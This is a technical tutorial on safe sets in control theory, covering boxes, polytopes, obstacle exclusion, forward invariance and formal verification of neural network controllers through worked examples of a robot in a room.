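# Safe Sets for Controlled Systems: Boxes, Polytopes, Obstacles and the Verification of Learned Controllers

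## Controlled systems, safe sets and what it means to stay inside one

A safe set is the collection of states that a controlled system may occupy, such as the positions a robot can take without hitting a wall. Engineers usually define it with linear inequalities, which describe a box or some other flat-sided region, and then remove the obstacles. Most of the theory is older than machine learning, but it has become more pressing because neural networks now serve as controllers, and nobody can tell from a network's weights whether it will keep a machine within its limits. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, consider a vendor who hands a finished neural network controller to a certification authority. The authority cannot retrain the controller and has to establish where, if anywhere, the controller is safe.

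### States, inputs and closed loops

The state x is a list of numbers that describes a system at one moment in enough detail that x and the future inputs determine everything that follows. The input u is the command. The dynamics are the rule that gives the state's rate of change in continuous time, x' = f(x, u), or the state one step later in discrete time, x⁺ = f(x, u). Motors and brakes have limits, so u must come from a set of admissible inputs.

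A controller is a function π that turns the state into a command, u = π(x). Substituting it into the dynamics gives the closed loop x' = f(x, π(x)), whose trajectory depends only on the starting state. A machine moves continuously, but a digital controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its command constant in between, so the same machine often has both a continuous-time and a discrete-time model.

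Two simple models cover many cases. In the single integrator, p' = u, the command u is the robot's velocity, so the robot can stop or reverse at once. Its state is its position p. In the double integrator, p' = v and v' = u, the command is an acceleration, so the state also includes the velocity v, and a moving robot needs time and distance to stop.

### A room with a block in it

Our example is a robot on the floor of a square room, −5 ≤ p1 ≤ 5 and −5 ≤ p2 ≤ 5, with a square block in the middle covering the points where |p1| < 1 and |p2| < 1. It simplifies a test case from *Safety verification of Neural-Network-based controllers* (Jouret, Saoud and Olaru, 2023), in which a network is trained to steer a single-integrator robot to a target in a room of the same size with two obstacles.

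Each wall contributes one linear inequality, a·x ≤ b, and the points that satisfy it form a half-space. The room is the intersection of four half-spaces. It is a box because each coordinate has its own lower and upper limit, and a box is a special case of a convex polytope, a bounded intersection of finitely many half-spaces. Jouret and colleagues write the general safe set as a polytope S minus obstacles O1, O2 and so on. The robot therefore has an inclusion constraint to stay in the room and an exclusion constraint to stay out of the block. The block's inequalities are strict, so the robot may touch its faces but not enter. The floor has area 100 and the block has area 4, so the safe set has area 96.

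A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The empty room is convex. With the block in place, the segment from (−3, 0) to (3, 0) passes through the block, so the remaining region is not convex.

### What a ReLU controller computes

Many neural network controllers consist of ReLU units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, z, and outputs max(0, z). A network with one input and two units is small enough to work out by hand. Let it set the robot's velocity in the p1 direction:

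u1 = max(0, 5 − p1) − max(0, 4 − p1)

| Position | First unit | Second unit | Command u1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 below 4 | 5 − p1 | 4 − p1 | 1 |
| p1 from 4 to 5 | 5 − p1 | 0 | 5 − p1 |
| p1 above 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot moves right at speed 1, then slows down over the last unit of distance and approaches the wall without crossing it. The command is piecewise affine, meaning that it is an affine function of position (a constant plus a multiple of p1) on each of three intervals. The formula changes only where a network unit switches on or off.

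With two or more inputs, the switching happens along lines or planes, and the pieces, once restricted to the room, are convex polytopes. Jouret and colleagues' network had two hidden layers of 128 units and split their room into about 1,000 of them. *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, notes that the number of pieces may grow exponentially with the number of layers. Growth tends to be slower in trained networks. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) cites experiments in which the count grew polynomially with the number of units, but the exponent was the number of inputs, so the count can still grow quickly for a system with many states. Because both integrators are linear, the closed loop is an affine system within each piece, which allows exact calculation and makes the structure valuable for proofs.

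### Clean tests, finite horizons and forward invariance

Suppose the two-unit network drives a single-integrator robot whose velocity in the p2 direction is fixed at zero. If the robot starts at (−4, 3), it passes the block at a distance and ends up at the right-hand wall. If it starts at (−4, 0), it reaches the face of the block after exactly three seconds and immediately enters it. This one controller is enough to distinguish three statements that are easy to confuse.

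Seeing no violation in tests establishes safety only for the runs that were tried. If every run starts in the right half of the room and none violates the constraint, starts in the left half remain untested. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) describes better methods, which actively search for disturbances that make a system fail, look for the most likely failure, or estimate the probability of failure. Finding one failure proves that the system can fail, but a search that finds none does not prove that it is safe.

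Simulated runs without a failure can support a statistical bound on a controller's safety, but they don't prove that it is safe. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) reports batches of 1,000 simulated runs from starting sets larger than its theory covered. Every run stayed safe, and the paper derives a bound for a new run at 99.9 percent confidence. It fairly describes this result as empirical evidence, since a controller with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each independent run would still have a 37 percent chance of completing 1,000 runs without a failure. The bound also assumes that new starting points come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which may not hold in an unlucky or hostile environment.

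The claim "no violation occurs within T steps", or T seconds in continuous time, covers every start in a given set, including untested ones. The usual way to prove it is to compute the reachable set, which contains all the states the closed loop can occupy at a given time, and check that it stays within the safe set up to time T. The guarantee ends at T: for the start at (−4, 0), "no violation within three seconds" is provable, but the robot enters the block just afterwards. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems*, point out that the guarantees of such finite-time tools do not readily extend to infinite time.

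Showing that no violation ever occurs requires a forward invariant set, which is a set the closed loop never leaves once it starts inside. If such a set lies within the safe set, every trajectory that starts in it stays safe for all time. Verifying this doesn't require an infinite computation. In discrete time, Song and colleagues show that it is enough for every state in the set to land back in the set after one step, because the same argument then applies to each new state. In continuous time, there is a corresponding test on the set's boundary.

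Guarantees over finite and infinite time can also be combined. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on safety filters, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) certify a starting state by checking that its trajectory stays within the constraints up to time T and ends in a smaller set already known to be invariant. For a car, that smaller set might consist of states where it is stopped in a safe place.

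In context, the "finite time" in Jouret and colleagues' "finite-time safety assessment" is how long the check takes to run. The property they verify holds for all t ≥ 0.

### What the specification allows, what a controller can hold, what somebody has proved

For the single-integrator robot, a controller that always commands zero velocity makes the whole safe set, of area 96, forward invariant, because the robot stays where it starts. Under the two-unit network, every start to the left of the block with |p2| below 1 ends in a collision. These starts fill a strip 4 units long and 2 wide. The rest of the safe set, of area 88, is forward invariant under this network.

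With the double integrator, no controller can prevent a collision from some positions that break no rule. If the robot can brake at a rate of at most 1 and heads for the right-hand wall at speed v, it needs a distance of v²/2 to stop. At p1 = 4 with v = 2, it needs 2 units but has only 1, so even under full braking it hits the wall about 0.6 seconds later. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) makes the general point that avoiding failure states one step at a time is insufficient, because the system may reach a state from which failure is unavoidable.

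A set is controlled invariant if some admissible controller can make it forward invariant. In discrete time, *Computing the Maximal Controlled Invariant Set for Neural Network Control Systems* (Ye, Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines this as every state in the set having at least one admissible input that keeps the next state in the set. The union of all controlled invariant sets within the constraints is the largest such set, and no admissible controller can keep the system within the constraints indefinitely if it starts outside this set. Hobbs and colleagues call it the viability kernel. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) calls it the maximal safe set and uses "safe" only for states in it, while a state that currently touches no obstacle is "collision-free".

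Papers define "safe set" differently. Song and colleagues use it for the set of all states that are not forbidden, which is natural when the specification is a list of inequalities. Hobbs and colleagues call that set the constraint set and use "safe set" for an invariant subset of it. The strength of a theorem about "the safe set" can therefore depend heavily on which definition the paper uses.

The set of states proved safe for a particular controller may be even smaller than the set that controller actually keeps safe. Hobbs and colleagues give an example with a double integrator in one dimension, where p and v must both stay between −1 and 1 and the controller is u = −p − v. If we ignore any limit on the input, the quantity 1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v² never increases along a trajectory (its rate of change is −0.2p² − 2v²), so the ellipse on which it is at most 1 is forward invariant. The ellipse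 fits inside the square and fills about 69 percent of it. Solving the equations shows that the state p = −1, v = 0.5 is also safe, because p and v stay within their limits forever from there, but the ellipse does not prove this because the state lies outside it.

A failed proof is therefore weak evidence of danger. α,β-CROWN, the verification program that Song and colleagues use, can return "true", "false" or "unknown" when checking whether a box maps into itself. "Unknown" means the program could not determine whether it does, and even "false" rules out only that box; a set of another shape might still be invariant. Song and colleagues therefore train a second, invertible network to change coordinates, so that a box in the new coordinates becomes a curved set in the old ones. They found a proved invariant set for each of their 45 test systems.

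### What a proof takes for granted

Every such proof concerns a model. The two-unit network commands exactly zero velocity at the right-hand wall, so under p' = u the robot never crosses it. If the floor slopes and adds a drift of 0.05 to the right, the robot does cross it. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantee is invalid where the real system deviates significantly from the model. The standard remedy is to add a bounded disturbance to the model and require robust forward invariance, meaning that the state stays in the set under every disturbance within the bound. The guarantee still depends on the assumption that real disturbances stay within that bound.

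The model can also fail between samples. If the controller acts every 0.1 seconds and the robot can move at speeds of up to 2 in each coordinate, the robot can go from (−1.05, 0.85) to (−0.85, 1.05) in one step. Both points are allowed, but halfway between them, at (−0.95, 0.95), the robot is inside the block. To rule this out, Song and colleagues enlarge the discrete-time invariant set by a bound on the motion between samples, here 0.2 in each coordinate, and require the enlarged set to avoid the forbidden states.

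The inequalities are also assumptions. They treat the robot as a point, so a round robot of radius 0.3 centred at (1.1, 0) satisfies all of them even though it overlaps the block. A proof based on them also doesn't account for somebody moving the block. Hobbs and colleagues separate the two kinds of question into verification, which checks whether the system meets its requirements, and validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs.

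Finally, the controller acts on the measured state, which may differ from the true state. If the position sensor reads 0.1 too low, the two-unit network is still commanding a velocity of 0.1 to the right when the robot reaches the wall, and the robot settles towards p1 = 5.1. Harapanahalli and colleagues allow for this by analysing the network at x + e instead of x, where the measurement error e can be anywhere in a known interval. The guarantee holds as long as the error stays within that interval.

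## Keeping the state in: boxes and convex polytopes

Many inclusion constraints start as a limit on a single quantity, such as the position of a wall or the top speed of a motor. Engineers collect the resulting linear inequalities in the form Ax ≤ b. Each row a of the matrix A, with the matching entry of b, stands for one requirement a·x ≤ b. For the double-integrator robot, whose state is (p1, p2, v1, v2), the list might include these rows:

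| Requirement | Row of A | Entry of b |
|---|---|---|
| p1 is at most 5 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| p1 is at least −5 | (−1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |
| v1 is at most 2 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 2 |
| p1 + v1 is at most 5 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 5 |

A lower limit is written with its signs reversed. The last row keeps the robot at least one second from the right-hand wall at its current speed.

Input limits can become rows too. A motor with a limit of 1 can deliver u = −p − v, the controller from the earlier one-dimensional example, only when −1 ≤ p + v ≤ 1. A designer who wants the formula to hold throughout the safe set adds those two inequalities to the list. A ReLU controller is piecewise affine, so the same step works on each piece.

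### Stacking rows

The states that satisfy both A1x ≤ b1 and A2x ≤ b2 are the solutions of a single system, formed by stacking the rows of A1 above those of A2 and b1 above b2. Suppose the robot must stay in view of a ceiling camera that covers only −2 ≤ p1 ≤ 6. Adding the camera's two rows to the room's four gives six rows, which describe the part of the room where −2 ≤ p1 ≤ 5.

The resulting set is always convex. If x and y both satisfy a row a·x ≤ b, any point between them has the form θx + (1 − θ)y with θ between 0 and 1. The left-hand side at that point is θ(a·x) + (1 − θ)(a·y), which is at most θb + (1 − θ)b = b. This holds for every row, so the whole segment between x and y stays in the set. However, all the inequalities in a list must hold at once, so no single list of linear inequalities can describe where a robot may be if it is allowed in either of two separate rooms.

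### Inequalities or vertices

A list of its vertices also describes a polytope, which is the set of all weighted averages of those vertices, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. By the Minkowski–Weyl theorem, every polytope has both descriptions. The list of inequalities is the H-representation, for half-spaces, and the list of vertices is the V-representation.

The two lists can differ enormously in length. A box in n dimensions has 2n inequalities, two per coordinate, but 2^n vertices, because each vertex picks the lower or upper limit in every coordinate. For n = 2 both numbers are 4, but for n = 20 they are 40 and 1,048,576. Conversely, the cross-polytope |x1| + … + |xn| ≤ 1, a diamond in the plane and an octahedron in three dimensions, has 2n vertices but needs 2^n linear inequalities. Eaves and Freund, in *Optimal Scaling of Balls and Polyhedra*, use these two shapes to show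 that converting either description into the other can take exponential time, because the answer can be exponentially long.

Freund and Orlin (1985) point out in *On the Complexity of Four Polyhedral Set Containment Problems* that each description makes different questions easy. If a polytope is given by inequalities, one can check whether it contains a point by substituting the point into each inequality. If it is given by vertices, the same check requires finding weights that express the point as a weighted average of the vertices, which is a small optimisation problem. Maximising a linear function is easier with vertices, because one can evaluate the function at each vertex and take the largest value, whereas inequalities require optimisation. Vertices also make it easy to apply a linear map to the set, since one only has to map each vertex.

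Most programs that convert inequalities to vertices use either the double description method or reverse search. The double description method adds inequalities one at a time and updates the vertices after each. Reverse search starts at one vertex and moves along edges to its neighbours. The survey *Polyhedral Control Design* (Houska, Müller and Villanueva, 2024) reports that for polytopes with exactly n edges at every vertex, reverse search takes time proportional to the number of vertices times the number of inequalities times n, which is practical when there are few vertices. A proof that relies on the conversion can be wrong if the program misses a vertex, because the only violation may be at that vertex. *Formally Certifying the Vertex Set of a Polyhedron Faster than Informal Enumeration* (2026) addresses this with a method that formally certifies the list of vertices produced by a reverse-search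 program.

### Emptiness, redundancy and the largest ball

Many questions about a list of inequalities can be answered by solving linear programs, without computing any vertices. Solving a linear program finds the largest value of a linear function c·x among the points that satisfy Ax ≤ b, or shows that there are no such points.

That report is already a test for emptiness, which catches contradictory specifications. If the camera covers only 6 ≤ p1 ≤ 9, its row −p1 ≤ −6 conflicts with the wall's row p1 ≤ 5, and adding the two gives 0 ≤ −1. Farkas' lemma, a basic result about linear inequalities, guarantees that every empty system has a proof of this kind, in which adding the rows with non-negative multipliers gives 0 ≤ c for some negative number c. Anyone can check the multipliers by arithmetic without trusting the solver.

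A row is redundant if the other rows imply it. To test row i, one maximises a_i·x subject to the other rows and checks whether the maximum is at most b_i. With the camera that covers −2 ≤ p1 ≤ 6, the largest p1 that the other rows allow is 5, so the row p1 ≤ 6 is redundant. The left-hand wall's row, −p1 ≤ 5, is also redundant, because the camera's limit, −p1 ≤ 2, is stricter. A program has to delete redundant rows one at a time, because if a specification lists p1 ≤ 5 twice, each copy is redundant given the other, and deleting both would remove the wall. Removing redundant rows matters for neural networks because describing one affine piece of a ReLU network directly takes one inequality per hidden unit. A network with 100 hidden units therefore gives 100 rows, although a piece of a two-dimensional room typically has only a few sides.

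A third linear program finds the largest ball inside a polytope. On a ball with centre c and radius r, the largest value of a·x is a·c + ‖a‖r, where ‖a‖ is the length of a, because the farthest point in the direction of a lies r beyond the centre. The ball therefore fits if a·c + ‖a‖r ≤ b for every row a·x ≤ b. These conditions are linear in c and r, so a linear program can maximise r. In the empty room, the largest ball has radius 5 and is centred at the origin. If the room also has the limit p1 + p2 ≤ 4, which cuts off one corner, the radius falls to about 4.1 and the centre moves to about (−0.9, −0.9).

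If the largest radius is zero, the set is flat, with no interior. If the program allows negative radii and the largest is negative, the set is empty. The centre is also useful because it is certain to lie well inside the set. Jouret and colleagues evaluate their network once in each piece, at the centre, away from the edges where the network's formula changes.

These tests are fast because linear programs can be solved quickly. Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the running time can be kept polynomial in the size of the problem, although his bound on the number of arithmetic operations depends on how many digits the data have. In November 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm without that dependence. This resolved one of the two big open problems in optimisation, as Huiberts describes them in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* The other was the polynomial Hirsch conjecture,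 which held that a reasonably short path of edges joins any two vertices of a polytope. Kalai (2026) describes OpenAI's disproof in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The disproof implies that the textbook simplex method, which walks along edges from vertex to vertex, cannot be fast on every polytope. Huiberts sees limited practical relevance, mainly because working versions of the method perturb the problem and don't follow the textbook walk exactly.

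### Fitting a box inside a polytope

Verification often produces a box that contains every state the system might occupy, and we must then check that this box lies inside the safe polytope. Checking every vertex of the box would work, but there is a much shorter test.

Let the box have centre c and half-widths r, so that each coordinate of a point in it is x_j = c_j + d_j, where d_j lies between −r_j and r_j. For one row of the polytope,

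a·x = a·c + Σ a_j d_j.

The coordinates of a box vary independently, so each term of the sum can reach its own maximum. If a_j is positive, the worst choice is d_j = r_j, and if a_j is negative, it is d_j = −r_j. Either way the term contributes |a_j| r_j. The box therefore satisfies the row exactly when

a·c + Σ |a_j| r_j ≤ b,

and it lies inside the polytope exactly when this holds for every row.

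The box with centre c = (2, 1) and half-widths r = (0.5, 0.2) satisfies the row x1 + x2 ≤ 4. The centre gives 3 and the half-widths add 0.5 + 0.2, so the largest value is 3.7, reached at the corner (2.5, 1.2), which leaves a margin of 0.3. The same box violates the row x1 − x2 ≤ 1.5. The centre gives 1 and the half-widths again add 0.7, so the value reaches 1.7 at the corner (2.5, 0.8). In eight dimensions the test takes one short sum per row, while the direct method would check 256 vertices.

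The formula is linear in c and r, so a designer can also use it to find how large a box can be. If the first box is scaled by a factor s around its centre, the condition becomes 3 + 0.7s ≤ 4, so s can be at most about 1.43.

The test also works when the position measurement has error or the robot is not a point. If a sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1 in each coordinate, the true position lies in a box of half-width 0.1 around the reading. To guarantee that the true position satisfies x1 + x2 ≤ 4, the reading must satisfy x1 + x2 ≤ 3.8. For a round robot of radius 0.3, the ball formula applies, and the robot's whole body stays in the room if both coordinates of its centre stay between −4.7 and 4.7.

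The test requires the largest value of a·x over the inner set, which Houska and colleagues call the set's support in the direction a. This value has a short formula for boxes and a similarly short one for zonotopes, which are sums of line segments.

### Which containment tests are hard

For other shapes, the difficulty of checking that one set lies inside another depends on how each is described. Eaves and Freund considered sets given by inequalities, by vertices, or as a ball with a known centre and radius, and found efficient tests for six of the nine combinations. They conjectured that the other three were intractable, and Freund and Orlin proved them co-NP-complete.

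| Inner set given by | Outer set given by inequalities | Outer set given by vertices | Outer set is a ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequalities | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Vertices | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | Polynomial time |
| Ball | Polynomial time | co-NP-complete | Polynomial time |

"Co-NP-complete" means that a "no" answer has a short proof, which here is a point of the inner set that lies outside the outer set. It also means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

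Most of the efficient tests for containment are simple. When both sets are described by inequalities, one maximises each row of the outer set over the inner set, which takes one linear program per row. When the inner set is described by vertices and the outer one by inequalities, it is enough to substitute each vertex into the inequalities. When both are described by vertices, a linear program checks whether each inner vertex is a weighted average of the outer ones.

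Freund and Orlin's proof shows why it is hard to check whether an inequality polytope lies inside a vertex polytope. It uses a version of the partition problem, which is to decide whether a list of whole numbers can be made to add up to zero by giving each number a plus or minus sign. The list 3, 1, 2 can, since 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. No known algorithm solves this problem efficiently for all lists. Each choice of signs is a corner x of the cube −1 ≤ x_i ≤ 1. If a is the list of numbers, the signed sum a·x is a whole number at every corner, so it equals zero exactly when −½ ≤ a·x ≤ ½. The problem is therefore to decide whether the slice of the cube between these two inequalities contains a corner of the cube.

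Within the cube, |x1| + … + |xn| reaches n only at the corners. If the slice misses all of them, the sum stays below n by at least some margin ε, which one can calculate in advance. The slice therefore fits inside the cross-polytope |x1| + … + |xn| ≤ n − ε exactly when it contains no corner. The cross-polytope has only 2n vertices, so the containment question is quick to write down, and a fast test for containment would solve the puzzle. The same argument works for a ball, because x1² + … + xn² also reaches n only at the corners.

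*Sum of Squares Certificates for Containment of H-polytopes in V-polytopes* (2014) notes that the problem stays hard even if the inner set is a cube, so the shortcut for boxes requires the outer set to be given as inequalities. The same paper shows that the problem is no longer hard when the dimension is fixed, as it is for a robot with two coordinates. For larger systems, one can use a test that proves containment when it passes but is inconclusive when it fails. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) gives linear conditions that serve as such a test for one hard case, in which the sets are affine images of polytopes given by inequalities.

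Based on the table, inequalities are the better way to represent a specification, because every entry in that column is polynomial. Vertices can be better once dynamics are involved. Villanueva and Houska (2026), in *Verifying Control Invariance of H-Polytopes is coNP-Complete*, prove that checking whether a polytope is controlled invariant for a linear system is co-NP-complete if the polytope is given as inequalities, but easy if it is given as a list of vertices.

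### Replacing curved limits with flat ones

Some physical limits are curved, so a verifier that accepts only linear inequalities needs a substitute for them. In *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024) studied a neural network that steers one spacecraft towards another in two dimensions. The original task was to enter a circle of radius 0.5 m around the target, which they replaced with a square of side 0.7 m, |x| ≤ 0.35 and |y| ≤ 0.35. The corners are about 0.495 m from the centre, so the square fits inside the circle, and any proof that the spacecraft reaches the square also proves that it reaches the circle.

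The square is an inner approximation, a simpler set that lies inside the true one. It covers only 62 percent of the circle's area, so a spacecraft can be properly docked and still fail the stricter test. An outer approximation, which contains the true set, can instead pass a spacecraft that is not docked. If the test used a square of side 1 m around the circle, a spacecraft at a corner would pass while 0.71 m from the target. For a set that the state must never leave, a proof of safety should likewise use an inner approximation. An outer one can show that a controller is unsafe, since any state outside it is also outside the true set.

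More inequalities give a closer fit. A regular polygon inscribed in a circle covers 64 percent of the circle's area with four sides, 90 percent with eight and 97 percent with sixteen. Houska and colleagues note that polytopes can approximate any bounded, closed convex set to any accuracy, but that the number of inequalities needed generally grows exponentially with the dimension.

Changing coordinates can make a curved constraint linear, though it may introduce nonlinearity elsewhere. In polar coordinates, the docking circle becomes a single linear inequality requiring the distance to be at most 0.5. Mandal and colleagues tried this and trained a working controller, but the equations of motion became highly nonlinear and the verification failed. They returned to Cartesian coordinates and measured progress by |x| + |y|.

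### What a box cannot express

A box limits each coordinate separately, so the limit on one cannot depend on the value of another. For example, with the stopping distance of v²/2 from the earlier example, a specification might require p1 + v²/2 ≤ 5 whenever the robot moves right at speed v. A box must meet this requirement at its worst corner, where position and speed are both at their upper limits. If the box allows speeds up to 2, it has to end at p1 = 3, even for a robot that is standing still. If it extends to p1 = 4.5, it has to limit the speed to 1 everywhere. A box with p1 up to 5 and speeds up to 2 violates the requirement, and no controller can keep the state inside it from every starting point.

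A polytope does better than a box because its rows can combine coordinates. For speeds between 0 and 2, the row p1 + v ≤ 5 from the start of this section is an inner approximation of the braking limit. Its boundary is the straight line between two points on the curve, (5, 0) and (3, 2). Adding the point (4.5, 1) replaces this row with two, p1 + 0.5v ≤ 5 and p1 + 1.5v ≤ 6, and reduces the safe area left out from 2/3 to 1/6.

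Polytopes cannot represent some couplings either. The docking spacecraft has a speed limit of 0.2 m/s at the target, rising by about 0.002 m/s per metre of distance. At 150 m, where the original version of the task starts, the limit is about 0.51 m/s. A box that includes the target would have to impose 0.2 m/s everywhere. A polytope could loosen the limit in some directions, but it could not reproduce the rule, because the allowed set is not convex. For example, a spacecraft may have the same 0.21 m/s velocity 5 m to the left of the target and 5 m to the right, but the state halfway between these two is at the target, where 0.21 m/s breaks the limit.

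Mandal and colleagues therefore replaced the curved lengths in the rule with piecewise linear approximations, without trying to make the set convex. A vector's length is its largest component in any direction, so they took the maximum over 400 evenly spaced directions. This slightly underestimates the length, and dividing by cos(π/400) turns it into an overestimate, with an error of at most about 0.003 percent in either case. They used the overestimate for speed and the underestimate for distance, so every error enlarged the unsafe region. A state satisfies the resulting rule if at least one of the 400 directions gives a distance large enough to permit the speed. A stack of rows cannot express this "or" condition, but their verifier, Marabou, can handle the maximum directly.

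## Keeping the state out: obstacles and the non-convex region they leave

Obstacles bring in the same kind of "or" condition. The robot is inside the block in the middle of the room when four inequalities hold at once: p1 < 1, p1 > −1, p2 < 1 and p2 > −1. It is outside as soon as one of them fails, which means that

p1 ≥ 1 or p1 ≤ −1 or p2 ≥ 1 or p2 ≤ −1.

The same holds for any polytope. A point is inside if it satisfies every row (an AND), and outside if it satisfies at least one row with the inequality reversed (an OR). The outside of an obstacle is therefore a union of half-spaces, one for each face. With several obstacles, the robot has to be outside all of them, so the safe set is an intersection of such unions (Stoican, Prodan and Olaru, 2013, *Hyperplane Arrangements in Mixed-Integer Programming Techniques*). The condition for the block can also be written as a single inequality,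 max(p1 − 1, −p1 − 1, p2 − 1, −p2 − 1) ≥ 0, which is the form that barrier functions use.

### When the remaining region is convex

With the block in the room, the safe set is not convex, because (−2, 0) and (2, 0) are safe but their midpoint (0, 0) is not. Therefore, no list of linear inequalities, however long, can describe it.

Convex sets approximate this safe set poorly. Every point of the block lies between two safe points, so the smallest convex set containing the safe set is the whole room, including the block. The largest convex set inside the safe set is a strip along one wall, such as 1 ≤ p1 ≤ 5, which covers 40 of the safe set's 96 units of area.

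Some obstacles leave a convex region. A cupboard along the whole right-hand wall, covering p1 > 3, makes the room narrower. A triangular cabinet across a corner, covering p1 + p2 > 8, replaces the corner with a slanted edge. But a square cabinet in the same corner, covering p1 > 3 and p2 > 3, leaves an L-shaped room that is not convex, since (5, 3) and (3, 5) are allowed and their midpoint (4, 4) is not.

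Removing a convex obstacle from a convex room leaves a convex region exactly when a single linear inequality can exclude the obstacle and nothing else. If the remaining region is convex, it and the obstacle are disjoint convex sets, so the separating hyperplane theorem guarantees a flat boundary between them. The part of the room on one side of this boundary is all obstacle, and the part on the other side is all free. The exclusion constraint is then one more row of Ax ≤ b.

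An obstacle can also disconnect the region. A partition that covers |p1| < 1 from the bottom wall to the top wall leaves two rooms, each 4 by 10. Both are convex, but a robot that starts in one cannot reach the other.

### Making room for the robot's body

Suppose the robot is a square with a half-width of 0.3 that moves without rotating. Like the round robot earlier, it fits between the walls only if both coordinates of its centre stay between −4.7 and 4.7. It overlaps the block exactly when its centre satisfies |p1| < 1.3 and |p2| < 1.3. The standard method is to enlarge the block to ±1.3, shrink the room to ±4.7 and still treat the robot as a point. This reduces the safe area from 96 to 81.6. Any position error adds to these margins.

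The enlarged obstacle is a Minkowski sum, the set of all points you get by adding a point of one shape to a point of another. *Control-Aware Separating Hyperplanes for Control Barrier Functions in Planar Navigation* (Ramachandiran and Kalaimani, 2026) enlarges each obstacle twice, first by a square of safety clearance and then by the mirror image of the robot's outline. The Minkowski sum of two convex polygons has at most as many edges as the two polygons have together. An L-shaped obstacle can be treated as two rectangles, because enlarging each rectangle and then joining them gives the same shape as enlarging the whole.

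For a round robot of radius 0.3, the exact enlarged block has rounded corners. The square of ±1.3 contains this shape and about 0.08 square units more, so using the square is safe but rules out slightly more space than necessary.

Enlarging obstacles to allow for the robot's size and position error affects narrow gaps most. It never makes an unsafe position look safe, but it can close the only route. Suppose a partition has a doorway 0.7 wide and the robot is 0.6 wide. The robot fits, but if its position is only known to within 0.1, the margin on each side is 0.4, which is half the robot's width plus the position error. The two margins add up to 0.8, so the enlarged halves of the partition overlap and split the safe set into two parts.

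If both bodies move, the constraint applies to the difference between their positions. Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs (2023), in *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection*, consider several small spacecraft that inspect another. Each body has a collision radius of 5 m, so any two centres must stay at least 10 m apart. The inspectors must also stay within 1,000 m of their target, which is an inclusion constraint. A further exclusion constraint protects their sensors by keeping the Sun out of view. Each sensor has a 60-degree field of view and always points at the target, so this constraint rules out a cone of positions.

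### Cutting the free space into convex pieces

One way to handle the OR is to list convex pieces whose union is the safe set. For the room with one block, each side of the block gives one piece: everything to the right of the block, to the left, above and below.

With ten box-shaped obstacles, the robot is on at least one of the four sides of each box, so there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, ways to choose one side per box. Each choice gives a convex set, but many of these sets are empty, since no point is both to the left of the leftmost box and to the right of the rightmost one.

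Extending the edges of the boxes into lines takes much less computation. Ten boxes have at most 20 vertical and 20 horizontal edge lines, which cut the room into at most 21 × 21 = 441 rectangles. Each rectangle is either entirely free or entirely blocked, because no edge passes through its interior.

The same idea works for slanted edges. Forty lines allow 2^40 combinations of sides, about 1.1 trillion, but few of them describe a region that exists. *On the Enumeration of a Certain Type of Hyperplane Arrangements* (2020) gives a formula for the maximum number of regions in any dimension. In the plane, n lines make at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, which is 821 for 40 lines. Parallel lines make fewer, so Stoican and colleagues enclose all their obstacles in shapes whose faces are parallel.

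The number of cells grows quickly with the dimension. Ten boxes give up to 21^3 = 9,261 cells in three dimensions and about 86 million in six. Most obstacles restrict only the position, even if the state also includes velocities, which helps keep the number down.

Merging neighbouring cells reduces the number further. The single block's four edge lines make nine rectangles. Eight are free, and they merge into four: two strips of 4 by 10 beside the block and two rectangles of 2 by 4 above and below it. Reiter, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Cascading of Planning and Control for Quadrotor MPC*, do this in three dimensions for a drone. Their program cuts the space at every face of the enlarged obstacles, tests the midpoint of each small box, and merges the free boxes along one axis and then along the others. Stoican and colleagues avoid listing the free cells by starting from the blocked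 cells, which are usually far fewer, and applying the kind of logic minimisation that engineers use to simplify digital circuits. In their example, five overlapping pieces cover the free region around two obstacles bounded by six lines.

Garcia, Hicks and Huchette (2023), in *Combinatorial Disjunctive Constraints for Obstacle Avoidance in Path Planning*, divide the space into triangles, and needed about 20 on average for scenes with three obstacles. *Informed Hybrid Zonotope-based Motion Planning Algorithm* (2025) subtracts the obstacles with exact geometry software, splits the rest into convex parts and stores them as hybrid zonotopes, which are sets whose descriptions include binary variables. Overlap between pieces is harmless when describing a single set, but *Discrete-Guided Diffusion for Scalable and Safe Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (2025) argues that it makes planning for many robots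 harder, because a robot may be in several pieces at once and the number of possible switches between pieces becomes very large. The paper's method produces pieces that do not overlap.

Convex pieces are useful for planning because a straight move between two points of the same piece never leaves it. A planner can therefore treat the pieces as the nodes of a graph, link those that touch or overlap, and search the graph for a route. Roboticists call this a graph of convex sets.

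### Convex pieces for a robot arm

The state of a robot arm is a list of joint angles, and straight walls become curved in those coordinates. Suppose a rigid link of length 1 pivots at the origin, so its tip is at (cos θ, sin θ). A wall requires the tip's horizontal coordinate to be at most 0.5, which is an inclusion constraint with one linear inequality. In terms of the angle, the constraint is cos θ ≤ 0.5, which becomes an OR because θ must be at least 60° or at most −60°. If a mechanical stop at ±180° prevents a full turn, the allowed set is also disconnected, and the arm cannot get from 90° to −90°.

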